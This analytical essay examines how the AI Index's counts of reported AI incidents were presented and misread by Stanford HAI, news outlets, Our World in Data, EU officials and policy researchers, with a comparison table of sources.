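Stanford HAI's *2023 State of AI in 14 Charts* (2023) covers the 26-fold rise under the heading "More AI, More Problems". The text is more carefully worded than the heading. HAI names AIAAIC, dates the rise from 2012 to 2021, uses the term "reported issues", and attributes the rise to growing awareness as well as growing use. It omits the warning that older incidents may be underreported, which matters a great deal because the baseline is so small. It also lists the Zelenskyy deepfake among the reported issues, although the count does not include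 that video.

Two years later, Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) used the heading "A Jump in Problematic AI". It calls the 233 incidents "a record high" and a 56.4% increase, citing AIID. HAI concedes that the data "isn't comprehensive" but concludes that it shows "a staggering increase in issues". This caveat covers only the undercount, not the possibility that AIID was catching a larger share of incidents than before. The summary also omits the warning that past totals change. "Record high" adds little, because by HAI's own account AIID's total has risen every year.

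Stanford HAI also left out "reported" at the front of the full *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), where one takeaway is that "AI-related incidents are rising sharply". It used the word again in 2026, when it described the chart on its web page as showing "reported AI incidents".

### In the press

The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023) is the most careful of the articles on the 2023 edition, despite its blunt headline. It names AIAAIC, gives the period as 2012 to 2021, explains why 2022 is missing and quotes HAI's warning about older incidents in full. It also dates the Zelenskyy deepfake to March 2022, so readers can infer that the video isn't in the count.

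Virtualization Review's *From Deepfakes to Facial Recognition, Stanford Report Tracks Big Hike* (2023) also has the right database and years, but "reported issues" became "misuse issues". The article credits the AI Index report with a sentence beginning "Chalk that up to", which actually comes from HAI's web summary. At least one journalist, then, was working from the summary, and its omissions matter for that reason. The article does make a useful point that HAI's summary lacks: the count predates ChatGPT and the wave of fakes that followed. (It overstates the age of the data, though. The count ended about 15 months before the article came out, not "at least two years".)

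Shorter notices did not tell readers this. In *2023 AI Index Report released*, Smith (2023) lists the edition's takeaways for AIhub, a site about AI research, and gives the rise as "26 times since 2012", without an end year, database or caveat. Smith was following HAI's own takeaway, which omits the same details. Someone who read this in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, would naturally assume the figure was up to date and that chatbots had contributed to it.

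New Atlas' *The bad and the ugly* (2024) gives the twentyfold rise since 2013 and the 32.3% rise from 2022, but not the count of 123. It names both AIID and AIAAIC without saying which supplied the figures. It also omits the word "reported" and introduces the figures with the remark that "these sorts of harms can and do happen". Of the five incidents it uses as examples, only one, a Tesla that failed to slow for a pedestrian, dates from 2023. Two are from 2022 and two are from early 2024, after the count had ended. One of the 2022 incidents is the death of a Tesla employee in a car that was allegedly driving itself. New Atlas notes that the employee was three times over the legal alcohol limit, so the AI's role in the death is debatable.

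The 2025 edition led to the strongest headline, Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* (2025). The headline omits the word "reported", and the article uses it in a different sense. According to the article, 233 incidents "were reported to the AIID in 2024", compared with about 150 "reports" in 2023. This wording suggests that the AIID takes complaints, but its entries come mostly from news coverage.

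One reader asked in the comments whether "only 233 people were offended enough to file a report", and what technology had ever had a better record. The number reassured some people because of the same misunderstanding that made the headline alarming to others. ComplexDiscovery's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), written for legal and cybersecurity professionals, could be misread in the same way, because it refers to "233 AI-related incidents reported in 2024 alone".

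In Kenya, The Star published two infographics from the edition on the same day. Wanyoike (2025), in *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024*, keeps the word "reported" but names no database, defines incidents as harms or near harms "caused by AI", and takes the rise as a sign of growing problems with safe deployment. The second infographic, *AI-related types of incidents reported by organizations in the past two years*, names AIID, but its figures aren't AIID's. It gives adversarial attacks as 56%, privacy violations as 55%, and three other types at between 46% and 51%. These add up to more than 250%, so they must come from a survey question that let organisations choose several types, whereas AIID collects public allegations and doesn't survey organisations.

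Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) handles the 2026 figures well. It keeps the word "reported", attributes the 362 incidents to AIID, and makes clear that the OECD's peak of 435 is for a single month. It also suggests that more cases enter the public record as companies deploy more AI. But it then claims that companies' own security teams face "a growing volume of signals". A count of incidents in the news is not evidence for that claim, though it may be true.

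The seven main examples compare as follows:

| Source | Figure | Is "reported" kept? | Database named | What the count stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | 26-fold, 2012–2021 | Only in a quotation | AIAAIC | Misuse |
| Virtualization Review | 26 times, 2012–2021 | Only for the examples | AIAAIC | Misuse |
| Smith | 26 times "since 2012" | No | None | Misuse |
| New Atlas | Over twentyfold since 2013; up 32.3% | No | AIID and AIAAIC | Misuse and harm |
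| Tom's Hardware | 233, up 56% | Yes, in the sense of complaints | AIID | Harm |
| Wanyoike | 233 | Yes | None | Harm and near harm |
| Help Net Security | 362, up from 233 | Yes | AIID and the OECD's monitor | Failures and misuse |

Some journalists take their numbers directly from AIID instead of the AI Index, which gives them newer figures. In July 2025, The National reported the revised total of 265 incidents for 2024 and a count of 163 for the first half of 2025, which was already the second-highest for any year.

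Booth (2026), writing in TIME, used AIID data to report that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and was careful to describe this as a rise in "reports of AI-related incidents". For the same two years, HAI's figures give 44% a year if its published increases of 32.3% and 56.4% are averaged, or 58% a year if the rate is calculated from the 93 incidents implied for 2022 and the 233 for 2024 (both rates are derived). Booth also found that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for all of 2024. That is fairly strong evidence of a rise in the count, because the newer period was two months shorter and had less time to collect late entries.

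### Our World in Data

Our World in Data's chart first used AIAAIC's numbers and later switched to AIID's, but its labels were only partly updated. Baselight, a site that hosts datasets, still has a copy of the original description under the title *Number Of AI Incidents And Controversies, 2012–2021 (AI Index, 2023)*. It explains what AIAAIC is and why 2022 is missing. Three tables appear below the description. One has ten rows, which fits the years 2012 to 2021, while the others have 12 and 13, which fit the 2024 and 2025 editions. The AIAAIC description is therefore apparently also attached to two tables of AIID numbers. Anyone who combined the tables without noticing this would find two very different values for 2021.

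The subtitle of the page that Our World in Data built from the 2025 edition still used AIAAIC's examples, the Zelenskyy deepfake and the prison calls. Their dates were now less of a problem, because the chart ran to 2024 and so included the events of 2022. AIID may have its own entries for them, but readers can't tell from the subtitle.

The notes beneath the chart explain the data's limits much better than the subtitle does, and better than HAI's web summary of the same edition. They say that AIID relies on media reports and probably undercounts incidents, that there is no agreed definition of a serious incident, and that past totals change. The last warning was needed because the chart went out of date. Our World in Data updated it on 8 April 2025, the day after the edition came out, and an archived copy from March 2026 still used that version, eight months after The National had found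 265 incidents for 2024.

In April 2026 Our World in Data adopted HAI's newer definition of an incident. It kept the word "reported" in its short description and added a note that undercounting is likely to be worse in regions with less media coverage. The data file assigns the whole series to a single place, "World", even though the collection leans towards English-language news.

### Official documents

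Policymakers seem to have rarely, if ever, quoted the AI Index's incident figures. Official documents on AI incidents tend to use another database or include no count.

The European Commission has the clearest need for such data, because the EU's AI Act requires it to review every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses of AI. For the first review, published as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), Commission staff searched mainly in AIM, the OECD's monitor, which had 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to the end of May 2025. AIID had roughly 430 over a period one month longer, a total derived from The National's figures.

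The Commission wanted to know which kinds of harm had already happened. It only needed to find examples of each kind, so it wasn't interested in the total number of incidents or whether it was rising. Its search found scams and AI-generated nude images, which people had also raised in a public consultation. The Commission warned that the databases are incomplete and unverified, that many incidents happened outside Europe, and that the summaries are often too short to classify. It therefore wrote of a "substantial part" or a "small part" of the incidents instead of giving percentages.

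To add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission has to consider how severe and how probable the harm is, and how widely people are likely to use the system. For that it would need something closer to a rate for each kind of system, so a growth figure such as 56.4% would not have helped much.

The Commission relied too heavily on the data in one case, when it rejected a proposal to treat AI tools for independent learning as high-risk partly because "no incidents involving those systems have been identified". A news-based monitor provides good evidence that something has happened, but the lack of a report is poor evidence that it hasn't. If an app taught thousands of people badly, few of those cases would make the news. The Commission also described AIM as a collection of "harms or near harms", which fits AIID better, since the OECD classes near misses as hazards.

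Two bills in the US Congress respond to the lack of data on AI incidents. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office argues in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country has had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents, security breaches and dangerous capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce. In *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, House Science Committee Republicans summarise a plan for a voluntary reporting programme and a national database, but give no incident figures. Neither argument for better records depends on a trend or a rate, though a rising count might make the bills seem more urgent.

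Three months after the 26-fold figure came out, Britain's House of Lords Library (2023) prepared a briefing for a debate on advanced AI. Its list of risks ranges from bias and privacy to existential risk but includes no incident count. The briefing cites Stanford research, but for definitions of AI.

Policy readers can also encounter AIID's data outside the AI Index. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the 2026 World Disasters Report used results from the tracker, which classifies incidents from AIID. The OECD's paper on trends relies on the OECD's own monitor.

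### Are safeguards falling behind?

Policy researchers have gone further than the officials. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, begins by describing a surge in incidents. Hoffmann attributes the surge to wider use of AI and infers that current approaches to preventing harm "may be falling short".

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate advanced AI, uses the AI Index's figures for a similar argument. It combines 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025 in one series and concludes that documented harm incidents "have more than doubled since 2023". The 2023 figure is a revised total, while the other two are first counts. The conclusion about the count still holds, because the increase is 2.4-fold from 149 and 2.9-fold from HAI's original 123 (derived).

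The paper then calls the figures severe underestimates, partly because laws such as the EU's AI Act set high thresholds for reporting. They probably are underestimates, but legal thresholds can affect AIID only indirectly, because it collects news and volunteers' submissions, not statutory reports. The paper's larger claim is that rising incident counts signal "a widening gap between deployment pace and assurance capacity", meaning that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check that it is safe.

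Supporting that claim would require a rate or a direct measure of how much checking goes on, and the AI Index's count is neither. Incidents can multiply while safety improves, as happened with driverless cars in 2025. Hoffmann's inference has the same weakness if "falling short" means that prevention is getting worse. If it means only that people are still suffering preventable harm, the individual incidents are enough to support it, whether the total rises or falls.
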